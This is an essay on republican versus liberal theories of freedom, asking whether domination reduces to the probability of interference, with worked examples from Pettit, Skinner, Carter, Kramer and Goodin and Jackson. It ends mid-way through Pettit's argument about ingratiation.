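# Whether Domination Reduces to the Probability of Interference

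## The question and the republican claim of 1997 and 1998

In republican political philosophy, domination is exposure to another person's unchecked power to interfere in one's life, whether or not that person ever uses it. The republican tradition runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city-states to the English and American revolutions. Its present-day defenders hold that domination alone makes someone unfree. Many liberals reply that unchecked power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. The modern dispute began with *Republicanism* (1997) by the philosopher Philip Pettit and *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) by the historian Quentin Skinner. The chief liberal critics have been Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson.

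The two sides argue over the same example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, a Persuasion interview with Yascha Mounk, Pettit adds that the master is gullible as well as gentle, so the slave easily outwits him and does more or less as he likes. Pettit concludes that the slave is still unfree, because he acts only with the master's permission and remains subject to the master's will.

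Someone who thinks of freedom as the absence of interference has two answers. One is that the slave is free for as long as the master leaves him alone, and that slavery is objectionable on other grounds. The more common answer today is that the slave is less free than a citizen, but for a different reason from the one republicans give: masters change their minds, so a person in someone else's power is more likely to meet with obstacles than one who isn't.

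How much the example proves therefore depends on how kindly the master is. Both sides can call the slave of an ordinary good-natured master unfree. The two accounts differ only as the master's good conduct approaches certainty, because the probability of interference then approaches zero while his power to interfere stays the same.

### Interference, negative liberty and uncontrolled power

Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. Isaiah Berlin made the term standard in a 1958 essay, and most liberal accounts of freedom descend from it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) broadly defines interfering with another agent's choice as removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A locked door removes an option, a fine replaces one, and a lie misrepresents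 one.

Interference must also be intentional or close to it, so a rockfall that blocks a road does not count. Negligence is a borderline case. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, was inclined to include it because a negligent agent could have foreseen the result and taken steps to avoid it.

Carter, Kramer and Hillel Steiner use a narrower concept, pure negative liberty, on which a person is unfree only when prevented from acting. A fine for speaking does not prevent anyone from speaking, but it does prevent them from both speaking and keeping the money. So when they measure a person's overall freedom, they count the freedom to perform combinations of actions.

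An uncontrolled power is a capacity to interfere that the person exposed to it cannot check. Older texts call it arbitrary power, but republicans disagree about what "arbitrary" means. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three answers. For Frank Lovett, a power is arbitrary if it is unconstrained. In Pettit's early work, it is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it, and in his later work, if those people do not control it. The article raises objections to all three. The choice among them matters little in the case of the kindly master, because his good nature is neither an external constraint nor something the slave controls.

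Pettit points out in the 2026 paper that "arbitrary" describes the power and not its use. A ruler with unchecked authority has arbitrary power even if every decision he makes is wise. Critics who miss this tend to suppose that republicans must decide which interferences are morally bad before they can say who is free.

### Pettit's three conditions

In *Republicanism* Pettit defined domination by three conditions. One person dominates another to the extent that:

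1. the first has the capacity to interfere with the second;
2. the first can do so arbitrarily, at their own discretion;
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the second.

Pettit's conditions for domination do not include probability, but they can be met to different degrees. In his 2002 restatement, he allows that a person may be able to interfere more or less easily, on a more or less arbitrary basis, and across a smaller or larger range of choices. The kindly master ranks near the top on all three. An employer who can dismiss a worker but has no power over his home or marriage ranks lower.

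On Pettit's account, a capacity to interfere must be one that an existing agent actually has and knows about. Someone who does not know that he has the means to ruin a neighbour is not yet able to do so in the full sense. The neighbour does not have to know, since people can discover years later that someone had them in his power and conclude that they were less free at the time than they thought.

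Pettit also separates the domination of a choice from the domination of a person, which is the serious complaint and arises when the power extends to the person's basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing their own affairs. His test of whether people have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, since a timid citizen may cringe before a neighbour who has no power over him and a slave may be too brave to cringe.

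### Capacity, disposition, probability and the act itself

It is easy to confuse the capacity to interfere, the disposition to interfere, the probability of interference and actual interference. Suppose an employer may fire a worker at will, and the worker is thinking of speaking at an election meeting. The employer has the capacity to interfere if she could dismiss him for speaking and knows that she could. She has a disposition to interfere if she would dismiss him for speaking. The probability of interference depends on her disposition and on other facts, above all whether he speaks. Actual interference occurs when she dismisses him or threatens to.

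Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in two chance that an employer would dismiss a worker for speaking, and a one in ten chance that he speaks. The chance that he is dismissed for speaking is then one in twenty. If he resolves to keep quiet, it drops to zero, although nothing about the employer has changed. It would be odd to say that he became free this way, and liberal critics usually rely instead on the conditional probability that someone would stop him if he tried to speak. That probability stays at one half however quiet he is.

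If the employer becomes convinced of the value of free speech, the conditional probability may also fall close to zero, but she keeps the capacity to interfere. Mounk mentions the real case of John Stuart Mill, who wished to renounce the rights over his wife that English law gave a husband, and found that he could not. He had no disposition to use these rights, but he still had the power because it came from the law rather than from his wishes.

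### Skinner's history and its critics

Skinner reached a similar position from the history of political thought. According to Dawson and de Dijn in *Rethinking Liberty before Liberalism*, he delivered *Liberty before Liberalism* as his inaugural lecture at Cambridge on 12 November 1997, and an expanded version went on sale the same day. In this work he recovered a theory of freedom he called neo-Roman. Roman law divided people into those under their own authority and those in someone else's power, and seventeenth-century English writers, including James Harrington and Algernon Sidney, applied this division to subjects and kings. For Sidney, a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as one who serves the worst.

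Skinner argued that rulers with discretionary powers may never use them, or may use them very gently, so that their subjects enjoy every civil right in practice. The subjects' liberty still depends on the rulers' goodwill, and the neo-Roman writers considered that dependence itself a loss of liberty. They objected to the existence of the royal veto, whether or not the king exercised it.

Skinner also described how dependence changes behaviour. He cited Harrington's remark that the greatest bashaw in Constantinople is only a tenant of his own head, liable to lose it if he offends the sultan. Such a person watches his words even when nobody has threatened him. The example matters for the later debate because it gives two reasons for calling the bashaw unfree, his dependence and the caution it produces. A liberal can explain the caution by the chance that he will lose his head.

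Not all historians have accepted this picture. *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review essay in Engelsberg Ideas, criticises Skinner for piling up quotations to show that a view was widespread while seldom testing arguments or disputing readings. If the criticism is fair, it weakens the claim about who believed what, but not the claim that this conception of freedom is coherent or the claim that it is the right one. Skinner still argued for liberty as independence in his 2025 book.

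The strongest early objection to the republican conception came from William Paley, long before the revival. Richard Price, a defender of the American colonists, had defined civil liberty in his *Additional Observations* as the power of a state to govern itself by its own will. On that definition, a state is free if it is subject to no other will. Paley rejected definitions of this kind in his *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). The book became part of the Cambridge curriculum and shaped the political thinking of the English elite well into the nineteenth century (Le Mahieu 2002, *Paley's Moral Philosophy*).

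Paley objected that such writers mistake the safeguards of liberty for liberty itself. For him, liberty was the absence of restraints that do not serve the public welfare. He valued government by consent because it makes useless restraints less probable, and he was ready to call a despotism equally free if the despot's edicts were as likely to serve the people as an assembly's laws. The conference paper *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* reasonably treats him as the forerunner of today's negative-liberty critics, since he already held that protection matters for the interference it makes unlikely.

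Pettit answers that law and freedom are more closely related than Paley supposed. He compared them in 2002 to antibodies and immunity. To have antibodies in the blood is to be immune; immunity is not a later effect of having them. In the same way, he suggested, to live under the right laws is to have the status of a free person. The comparison shows that a safeguard can be part of the good it protects, but only for goods that resemble immunity. It clarifies the disagreement but does little to settle it, because Paley could answer that freedom resembles health, and that we value antibodies because they keep us from falling ill.

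### Domination without interference, and interference without domination

The case for a separate concept rests on examples in which domination and interference come apart, and they do so in both directions.

The kindly master is the standard example of domination without interference. Another is the indulgent husband, and Pettit has used Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who lets his wife Nora do nearly everything she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) sets out the republican reading of such a marriage. If a society's norms permit husbands to frustrate their wives' choices, a wife is subject to her husband's power whether he likes it or not, and other people will treat her accordingly, for example when they decide whether to offer her a job. A third example, the employer in an unregulated labour market, has the most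 bearing on present policy, since many American employers may still dismiss workers at will.

Whole peoples can be in the same position. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, which taxed the American colonies, and declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The interference stopped, but Parliament still claimed the power to interfere, and Pettit counts the declaration among the great grievances of the decade.

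Interference can also occur without domination. A law restricts people and threatens them with penalties, but if they control the lawmakers, nobody imposes it on them at will. Similarly, when Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing, they interfere with him without dominating him, because they are following his instructions.

Ulysses alone gave the order to be tied up, so he controlled the interference more fully than a citizen controls a law. She has only a small share in that control and may have voted against the law. In 2002 Pettit answered this difficulty by requiring that lawmakers be forced to track the interests that citizens could openly avow as common to them all. This does not settle whether any state meets the requirement.

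Pettit and Skinner disagreed about the law. Skinner held that republicans opposed both domination and interference, and he feared that Pettit had attributed to them the paradox that obeying the law makes a person free. Pettit denied the paradox. He said that a fair law conditions freedom without compromising it, so the taxpayer or the prisoner is "nonfree" to do certain things but not unfree in the way a slave is. The table lists the verdicts on all four combinations, with Skinner's position as Pettit reports it.

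| Situation | Example | Freedom as non-interference | Skinner | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A secure citizen left alone | Free | Free | Free |
| Both | The victim of an assault | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Domination only | The slave of a kindly master | Free, if nothing is likely to go wrong | Unfree | Unfree |
| Interference only | A citizen under a fair law | Unfree to that extent | Unfree | Restricted, but not unfree |

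Only the third row bears directly on probability. A liberal who dislikes the verdict in the last row can ignore interference that the affected person controls and still count the rest by its likelihood. A liberal cannot make a similar adjustment for the kindly master, because he does not interfere at all.

### Three questions

The claim that domination "reduces to" the probability of interference has at least three meanings, and authors on both sides have shifted between them.

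There is little dispute that domination and probable interference are different things. A tax authority is almost certain to interfere with a taxpayer but need not dominate her, and a kindly master dominates even though he is very unlikely to interfere. Moen (2020) reports in *The Republican Dilemma* that Carter and Kramer themselves accept that the republican and pure negative concepts of freedom are clearly different.

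A second question is whether that probability measures how much freedom people lose through domination. Carter and Kramer think that it does. They hold that the difference between the concepts does not matter when we judge how free a person or a society is, or decide how to design institutions that promote freedom. Carter calls this the equivalent-judgments thesis. A single case in which the two accounts must lead to different judgments would count against it.

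The third is whether the probability of interference explains what is wrong with domination. The liberal critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that only the raised probability can adequately explain the fear, exposure and precariousness that republicans describe. Pettit replies in his 2026 paper that a person under another's power has two separate grounds for concern. One is the chance of suffering interference, which matters more or less as interference becomes more or less likely. The other is the fact of being under someone's power, which remains a concern however unlikely that person is to use it.

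A yes to the second question does not imply a yes to the third, because one quantity can track another perfectly without explaining why the other matters. In a society where everyone with uncontrolled power used it on one occasion in ten, the number of such powers a person faced and the interference she could expect would rise and fall together, and an official could use either to estimate the other. This correlation would not show whether the power is bad because of the interference it leads to, or whether it would be bad even if it led to none.

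Pettit's 2002 article compares a robbery with an accident that costs the victim the same amount of money and closes off the same choices. Most people think the robbery is worse. If freedom depends only on which choices remain open, the two losses of freedom are equal, so the extra wrong in the robbery must come from something else. Pettit attributes it to the domination that the robber assumes over the victim. A defender of Carter's measure can agree with all of this and still hold that the extra wrong is not a further loss of freedom.

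The same article lists three evils of domination. Domination restricts choice, partly because dominated people censor themselves. It makes planning difficult, since any plan depends on someone else's whim. It also lowers a person's standing, because someone who can speak freely only because others allow it cannot command their attention and respect. It seems that the probability of interference could capture the first two evils, at least in large part. The loss of standing is harder to capture this way, since Pettit holds that it persists even when the dominated person thinks interference unlikely.

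It is also the evil least securely connected with freedom. Niko Kolodny argued in 2023 that the real complaint behind talk of domination is about being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and he does not treat this as chiefly a complaint about liberty. If he is right, probability fails to explain the wrong of domination, and so does Pettit's account of unfreedom. The example of the kindly master's slave cannot settle the matter alone. Jake Zuehl observed in 2024, in a remark that Pettit quotes with approval, that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined". The slave is exposed to interference, subject to a master's will and ranked as an inferior, and the intuition that something is badly wrong does not show which of these causes it.

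## 1999 to 2003: measuring unfreedom by the probability of prevention

Most liberal critics agreed that the slave of a kindly master is less free than a citizen, but they wanted to explain why without the concept of domination. Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) offered a way to do so. According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Matthew Kramer* page, Kramer's main aim was to show that we can measure each person's overall freedom and the aggregate freedom of a society. Carter had the same aim, and both drew on earlier work by Hillel Steiner. Paley had valued safeguards because they make restraints less likely, and Carter and Kramer added a way to measure how much freedom those restraints take away.

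### Single actions

On the pure negative account, preventing an action means making it physically impossible, whether or not the person wants to do it. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen 2023) takes a contrary example from Hobbes, who thought that locking a tennis court makes a man unfree to play only if he has formed the will to play. The man could then free himself by losing interest in tennis. Carter, Kramer and Steiner avoid this result by leaving desires out of the definition.

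On this view, a specific freedom, the freedom to do one particular thing, has no degrees, because either somebody prevents the action or nobody does. A person is still free to perform an action that is costly, frightening or unwise.

The obstacle must also come from other people. If a snowdrift blocks my door, I cannot leave the house, but nobody has made me unfree to leave. Carter and Steiner conclude that I remain free to leave, since they hold that a person is always either free or unfree to do something. Kramer identifies freedom with ability, so for him I am neither free nor unfree to leave. The disagreement affects how they measure freedom but matters little for the kindly master's slave, because the only obstacle at issue in his case is another person.

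### Prevention that never takes place

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner defined one person's action as preventing another's if the two cannot both occur. Actions that can occur together are "compossible".

In Steiner's example, you are in a room with an open door, and I will lock the door if you try to leave. You stay in your chair, so I never lock it, but you are still unfree to leave because any attempt would fail. Writers call this subjunctive prevention, and Kramer says that both the attempt and the obstruction "can remain hypothetical". Such cases are common in everyday life. A person with no money who tried to walk out of a shop with a jacket would probably be stopped, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason for thinking that poverty reduces negative liberty.

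As Moen observes in his thesis, republicans often overlook subjunctive prevention and argue as if their opponents counted only actual obstruction. A master who would stop his slave from leaving the estate makes him unfree to leave, even if the slave never tries. The liberal account therefore covers much of what republicans say about unused power, but not all of it, because subjunctive prevention depends on what the master would do, and a kindly master would let the slave leave.

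### Threats and combinations of actions

Threats are harder for the pure negative account to explain. A robber who says "Your money or your life!" makes keeping the money much less attractive, but not impossible. Steiner holds that attractiveness depends on the victim's desires and so has no place in a description of freedom. On his account, the victim becomes unfree only when the robber carries out the threat.

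Most laws threaten punishment rather than physically stop people, so this view seems to have the awkward consequence that a law against public speaking takes no freedom away from those who obey it.

Carter's solution is to count combinations of actions over time. A law that punishes speech with prison leaves a person free to speak now and free to go for a walk next week, but not free to do both. Overall freedom depends on the number of combinations open to a person, so threats reduce it even where they remove no specific freedom.

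A simplified count shows how this works. Suppose that a person can do either x or y now, and either z or w later. There are four combinations:

- x, then z
- x, then w
- y, then z
- y, then w

Now someone threatens to block z if the person does x. All four actions are still available, since the person can do x, or do z after y. But if the threat is genuine, the person can no longer do x and then z. If the threatener would certainly carry it out, three combinations are left.

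Usually it isn't certain that the threatener would block z after x. If the probability is p, the expected number of combinations is 4 − p. That is 3.1 for a serious threat with p = 0.9, and 3.99 for an idle one with p = 0.01.

This count depends less on what the threatener says than on what he would do. A bluffer who would never carry out his threat removes no combination, even if he terrifies his victim, while someone who says nothing but would certainly block z removes one. Moen writes that the loss depends on the threat's credibility, by which he means the probability that the threatener would enforce it. In everyday speech, a threat is credible if people believe it, and this difference creates a problem for the account when we ask where p comes from.

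The same method applies to favours. Kramer describes a bully, Barry, who stops Ernest from eating an apple now but lets him eat it later, once Ernest has curried favour with him. On Kramer's analysis, Ernest does not gain a freedom by grovelling. Moen explains that Ernest was free from the beginning to eat the apple later, because a course of action open to him ended with his eating it. He lacks the combination of keeping his dignity and later eating the apple. Someone who can eat an apple without first pleasing a bully has more combinations open to him, and to that extent is freer.

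*Measuring specific freedom* (Braham 2006) proposes defining a person's freedom to do a particular thing as the conditional probability that they would succeed. On this definition, a slave whose master would almost certainly let him travel has a freedom to travel close to 1. For Carter and Kramer, by contrast, he either has that freedom or lacks it, and they use probability only to estimate how much freedom he has overall.

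### The formula for overall freedom

A bare number of combinations means little until we know how many there might have been. In 1983 Steiner proposed a fraction, and Carter adopted it. In its simple form, a person's overall freedom is

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of things that nobody prevents the person from doing and U is the number of things that somebody prevents them from doing. In Carter's version, the things that we count are combinations of actions. The result is 1 for someone whom nobody prevents from doing anything, and 0 for someone whom others prevent from doing everything. In the example above, F + U is always 4, so the threat reduces the person's expected freedom from 1 to 0.775 if p is 0.9, and to 0.9975 if p is 0.01.

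Kramer also argues for a ratio rather than a simple count of freedoms. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, explains why Kramer needs one. Suppose that two people can each perform 5,000 actions, but other people prevent the second from performing 1,000 more. A simple count would make them equally free, whereas Steiner's fraction gives 1 for the first and about 0.83 for the second. But because Kramer leaves out natural inabilities, the same fraction would also give 1 for a person who could do only one thing and whom nobody prevented from doing anything. A ratio that suits his definitions therefore has to rise with the number of a person's freedoms, as well as with the share of actions that others don't prevent.

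To use any such formula, we must also decide what counts as one action. Movements are infinitely divisible, and the same movement can be described in many ways, such as writing or doing homework. Carter counts a movement once, however we describe it, and divides space and time into equal units as small as the smallest movements that interest us. In Huseynli's example, a man can visit a museum on the five days a week when it is open. If we count by days, his freedom to visit is 5/(5 + 2), or about 0.71. If the museum also closes for lunch and we care about that, we should count by hours.

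The philosopher Michael Garnett objects that there is no independent reason to prefer one unit for measuring freedom to another. Huseynli replies by comparing a prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only his thumb with a free man who can move everything except his thumb. No unit that anyone has an honest reason to choose would make the two equally free. This is a good answer when the difference is large, but it is less reassuring in the case of the kindly master, where the whole dispute may be over a difference as small as 4 versus 3.99.

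The scores also depend on how large an area we consider. Suppose two people live in a small town that offers 10,000 possible actions. Others prevent the first from performing 5,000 of them and the second from performing 9,980. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.002, so the first appears to be 250 times as free. If we include the surrounding region, which offers 100,000 actions, and the number of prevented actions stays the same, the scores become 0.95 and about 0.90. The first person is still freer, but only slightly. The formula is therefore better for ranking people than for measuring how much freer one of them is, and that measurement matters if we want to know how serious a loss the slave suffers.

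### Why people under uncontrolled power are usually less free

The liberal explanation of the slave's condition starts from the master's power to block many of the slave's actions, now or later, with nothing to prevent him from doing so. Other things being equal, the master is more likely to block them than someone who would be punished for it. A higher probability of prevention means fewer expected combinations, so the slave is less free than a citizen, even if the master never interferes. Kramer claims that his theory of negative liberty can show this without help from republicanism.

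A master who rarely interferes may still take away a good deal of his slave's freedom over a lifetime, because small probabilities of interference can add up. Suppose a slave faces ten choices in a row, each between two actions, which gives 1,024 possible courses of action. If there is an independent one in a hundred chance each time that the master will block what the slave chooses, each course has about a 90 per cent chance of staying open throughout, and the expected number of open courses is about 926. Over a hundred such choices, each course has only about a 37 per cent chance of staying open.

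But the result depends on what makes the master's behaviour uncertain. The calculation assumes a moody master who might turn on the slave at any time. If instead his character is fixed but unknown, and there is one chance in a hundred that he is a tyrant who would block everything, the expected loss is 1 per cent whether the slave faces ten choices or a thousand. The republicans' kindly master is closer to this second case, because his good nature is supposed to be fixed. The liberal explanation is therefore weaker for the slave in Pettit's example than for the slave of an ordinary master.

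The connection between uncontrolled power and lost freedom is also empirical. The definition of such power does not determine how often people will use it. If everyone who held it were as reliable as the best-behaved citizens under the law, those exposed to it would lose no more negative liberty than anyone else. Berlin had made a similar point about governments when he wrote that negative liberty has no necessary connection with democracy. Liberals claim that masters and despots are in fact more dangerous than people whom the law restrains, as experience often confirms, whereas republicans claim that the subjects of masters and despots would be unfree even if their rulers were no more dangerous than other people.

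Carter acknowledged in 2008 that his earlier criticism had left unclear why republican and liberal judgments of how free people are might agree. Domination might ultimately be the same thing as probable prevention, or the two might be distinct but usually occur together, and the calculations are the same in either case.

Carter and Kramer treat legal protection as one means among others of reducing the probability of prevention. Suppose that a new law lowers the chance that a master will block z after x from 0.9 to 0.01. The slave gains 0.89 of a combination, and he would gain exactly as much if the master became kinder and the chance fell by the same amount. For Pettit, the law makes the slave free in a way that kindness never could. On Carter and Kramer's account, the law also reduces the master's freedom, since it works by threatening him and so removes some of his combinations. Liberals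 who want to know whether the law increases freedom in society have to weigh the slave's gain against the master's loss.

### Freedom without moral judgment

The main attraction of the pure negative account is that people who disagree about right and wrong can still agree about who is free. A burglar who deserves to be in prison is as unfree to leave his cell as an innocent man in the next cell.

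This is useful for a theory of justice that says how freedom should be distributed. Huseynli argues that Pettit and the libertarian Robert Nozick cannot use freedom in this way because their arguments are circular. Each recommends a form of government on the ground that people are freest under it, but has already built his political ideal into his definition of freedom. A critic who rejects Nozick's minimal state, or Pettit's republican constitution, therefore has no reason to accept the corresponding definition.

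Pettit's treatment of the law is the part of his theory most open to this complaint. His exemption for fair laws depends on which interests citizens could openly avow as common. Moen explains that interests pass this test because they respect everyone else's standing as a free and equal member of society. To apply the test, we must first know what treating people as free and equal requires, which looks like a moral question. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", partly because "arbitrary" suggested something morally unacceptable, but Moen thinks the distinction still depends on moral judgments.

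The complaint has less force in simpler cases. Pettit imagines a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. That evening he asks for the key and she refuses. On the pure negative account, she makes him unfree to have a drink. Pettit says she does not, because she is following his instructions. We can find out what instructions he gave without a moral theory, whichever answer is better.

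The objection that republican freedom is moralised does not apply to the kindly master, who does not interfere and so has no interference to excuse. A republican could accept, as Skinner does, that even fair laws restrict freedom, and still hold that the slave is unfree because he lives under another's uncontrolled power. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt Pettit's exemption for fair laws, but it does not show that the slave's loss of freedom is only a matter of probability.

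Leaving out moral judgment also creates a problem. If all movements count equally, a master who would block only his slave's attempts to worship hardly affects the total. Ronald Dworkin, and John Rawls in his later work, denied that freedom is valuable as such. On their view, equal liberty means that people should have certain important liberties, which we choose by appeal to other values. Carter answers that people also value freedom apart from any particular use they have for it. A prisoner is delighted to be released even if he hasn't decided what to do, and none of us knows exactly what we will want in ten years. This is a good reason to care about the total, but it doesn't show that the total captures everything a slave has lost.

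### Whose probability?

The first difficulty for the account is what p stands for. Moen describes it as the probability that another person prevents the action. It must be this rather than a degree of unfreedom, because a specific freedom either exists or does not. But someone who knew everything about the master's character and circumstances might know for certain whether he would block z after x. For that observer, p would be 1 or 0, and the slave would have three or four combinations, not 3.1.

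Intermediate figures seem to reflect somebody's lack of information, so we need to know whose, and at what time. After twenty quiet years, a slave might put the chance of interference at one in a thousand, while a neighbour who has heard that the master is ruined and about to sell the estate might put it at one half. The slave has 3.999 combinations on the first estimate and 3.5 on the second. If the master's creditors arrived at noon, it is unclear whether the slave became less free then or had been less free all morning without knowing it.

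The slave's own estimate is the least promising choice for Carter and Kramer, because he would then become freer whenever someone deceived him into underestimating the danger. It also fits poorly with what Carter's account implies about ignorance. Garnett describes a man locked in a room that opens with a seven-digit code he does not know. Nobody prevents him from pressing the right keys, and Huseynli accepts that Carter must therefore call him free to unlock the door. If not knowing the code does not reduce the man's freedom, it is hard to see why the slave's beliefs about his master should affect the slave's freedom.

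The remaining options are a chance that exists in the world whatever anyone believes, and the best estimate on the evidence available at the time. On the first, there may be no chance that a master whose kindness really is settled will interfere, in which case his slave has all four combinations. On the second, we still have to decide which evidence to use. The probability of interference might be high judged by the record of masters in general, but close to zero judged by this man's record. The claim that people under uncontrolled power are usually less free is about masters in general, whereas Pettit's example concerns one man whose good nature is part of the description.

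## 2007 and 2008: the case for counting only probable interference, and Pettit's reply

Carter and Kramer arrived at probability by counting the actions open to a person. In "Freedom from Fear" (2007), Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson instead asked when a person ought rationally to fear interference, and concluded that her freedom depends on how probable the interference is. Pettit replied in "Freedom and Probability" (2008) that nobody becomes free merely by winning over a powerful person, any more than by ceasing to want what that person forbids.

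### Actual, possible and probable interference

Goodin and Jackson imagine wanting to paint their house white when a city ordinance forbids it. In a passage that Goldwater (2020) quotes in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, they ask whether they should fear the city only "when the constable knocks at the door, handcuffs in hand". That would be too late, since the threat was real long before the knock. But being afraid whenever there is any chance of a constable appearing would be premature. They think we should first find out how likely that is.

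Each of these answers goes with a view of freedom:

- **Actualism:** freedom is the absence of actual external impediments to action.
- **Possibilism:** freedom is the absence of possible external impediments.
- **Probabilism:** freedom is the absence of probable external impediments.

Goodin and Jackson defend probabilism. According to Markoc's *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom* (2011), they argue that actualism rests on a bad inference, because a master's good conduct so far does not guarantee his good conduct tomorrow. Markoc adds the example of a slaveholder who has always been brutal but treats his slaves well for a while to get more work out of them. The slaveholder does not interfere during this time, but it would be strange to call the slaves free.

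These points refute an actualist who counts only past and present interference, but not one who also counts interference that will in fact happen, because the deceitful slaveholder will soon return to his old ways. Only a case in which no interference ever happens could refute the second kind. The kindly master is such a case, but his good nature also makes interference improbable, so the case is a problem for probabilists too.

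Goldwater thinks we need not choose among the three views if we understand actual interference more broadly. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner even while he sits still, and an ordinance interferes with everyone subject to it even when no constable comes to enforce it. The interference is actual even though the prisoner's escape is merely possible, just as glass is actually fragile when nobody is dropping it.

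This is convincing about the white house. But Goldwater also has to explain laws that nobody enforces. He compares them to prison walls weak enough to get through, which do not make a prisoner unfree. A law that the police enforce half the time falls between a solid wall and a weak one. To say how much freedom it takes away, we would have to know how often they enforce it, which is a question about probability.

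### The argument from cost

Almost any interference is possible, so a possibilist seems to have no way of deciding which interferences to prevent. Goodin and Jackson argue that a very unlikely interference is not worth preventing.

Suppose a city can afford only one of two measures. It can cut the chance of unlawful eviction this year from 0.3 to 0.1 for each of a hundred tenants. Or it can abolish a forgotten power that allows the mayor to evict one particular family. The chance that he would use this power this year is one in ten thousand. The first measure prevents 20 evictions on average and the second prevents 0.0001. Yet a strict possibilist would have to prefer the second, because the first leaves all hundred evictions possible.

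Markoc makes a similar point by comparing possibilism to the rule that we should always avoid the worst possible outcome. The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by that rule. A person who tried would never leave the house, because a car might hit her.

The argument from cost shows what the city should do first, but not what freedom is. The mayor's forgotten power might make the family less free even if abolishing it would be a poor use of public money. Harsanyi's objection has a similar gap when we turn it against republicans. Pettit holds that it is bad to live in a master's power whatever the chance of cruelty, and he does not give great weight to a small chance.

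According to Markoc, Pettit replied that a state with unlimited resources should take away people's option of interfering, or at least attach penalties to it. This assumption sets cost aside and leaves the main disagreement over whether removing a master's power does more for his slave's freedom than making him equally unlikely to interfere.

Probabilists do not always make clear whether a small probability of interference makes us slightly unfree or not unfree at all. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* presents the view that we are unfree in proportion to the probability of interference, but also that the risk of violent attack in societies under the rule of law is low enough to ignore. Markoc also starts by treating unfreedom as proportional to probability, but ends by taking only the more probable interferences seriously.

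But a view that weights chances in proportion to their size still gives a small chance some weight. Suppose that 10,000 strangers in a city each have one chance in 100,000 of attacking a particular resident this year. It would be silly for her to fear any one of them, but if the chances are independent, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one will attack her. Probabilists should therefore keep the small probabilities and add them up.

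### Rational fear as a measure

The appeal to rational fear suggests whose probability matters. Following Goodin and Jackson, Markoc chooses subjective estimates with some rational basis in the facts, and he proposes that people revise them by Bayes' theorem as they watch how others behave.

Suppose A wants to do y, and B has the power to stop her. She thinks B is equally likely to be harsh, in which case he would block y with probability 0.8, or gentle, in which case he would block it with probability 0.05. Her estimate of the probability that he would block y is the average, 0.425. She tries y once and he lets her do it. Her probability that he is harsh then falls to about 0.17, and her estimate for the next attempt falls to about 0.18.

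That is a sensible way for A to decide whether to try again. But B has not changed, so it is odd to say that A has become much freer. She seems only to have learned that she was probably freer than she thought. Markoc himself says that a slave whose master used to mistreat him will judge his freedom to be lower than it is. This makes sense only if the slave's freedom can differ from his own reasonable estimate of it. Rational fear is therefore a better guide to what people under another's power should do than to how free they are.

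### Pettit's table and Berlin's argument about adaptation

Pettit's reply starts with a person, A, who has a choice between two options, x and y, and a second person, B, who is in a position to interfere with that choice. A may choose either option, and B may be well or ill disposed towards her choice, which gives four possible situations. Suppose that A in fact chooses x and B is happy to let her. The table below shows in which situations A must escape interference to count as free, according to each of Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit.

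| | B is well disposed | B is ill disposed |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses x | Hobbes, Berlin and Pettit | Pettit only |
| A chooses y | Berlin and Pettit | Pettit only |

For Hobbes, A is free if nobody stops her from doing what she wants to do. In 1958, Berlin had similarly described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling a person's desires. He withdrew this description in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implied that people could become free by getting rid of their desires, so that a prisoner could become free by learning to like his cell. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open, not on whether a person wants to go through them.

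Some numbers show what Berlin's argument rules out. Suppose that A chooses x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1. B would block x with probability 0.05 and y with probability 0.8. The chance that B interferes is

(0.9 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.125

If A gives in to B's wishes and always chooses x, the chance of interference falls by more than half, to 0.05. Anyone who measures her unfreedom by the chance that she actually suffers interference would have to say that she has made herself freer.

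The better measure adds up B's probabilities of blocking each option, 0.05 and 0.8. It ignores how often A chooses each option, so her adaptation does not change the result. The sum, 0.85, is the average number of options, out of two, that B would block, not a probability. On average, then, 1.15 options are open to A.

Carter and Kramer already measured freedom in roughly this way, since they counted what a person could do, not what she was likely to do. Goodin and Jackson can do the same. Their ordinance reduces people's freedom to paint their houses white even if nobody has bought any paint. Berlin's argument therefore does not refute probabilism, but Pettit uses it as the model for another argument that is meant to refute probabilism.

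### The argument about ingratiation

A can also lower the chance of interference by working on B. She can flatter him, thank him for small favours, take his side in quarrels and never give him cause for annoyance. Pettit argues that this does not make her free either. He restated the argument in 2011, in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference", and its steps are roughly these:

1. Suppose that A is free to choose between x and y as long as B would not interfere with either.
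2. Then A is unfree if B would block one of them.
3. But she would be free if B were willing to allow both, even if he kept the power to block them.
4. So A could make herself free by ingratiating herself with B, without reducing his power.
5. It is absurd that she could make herself free in this way.
6. So the supposition is false.

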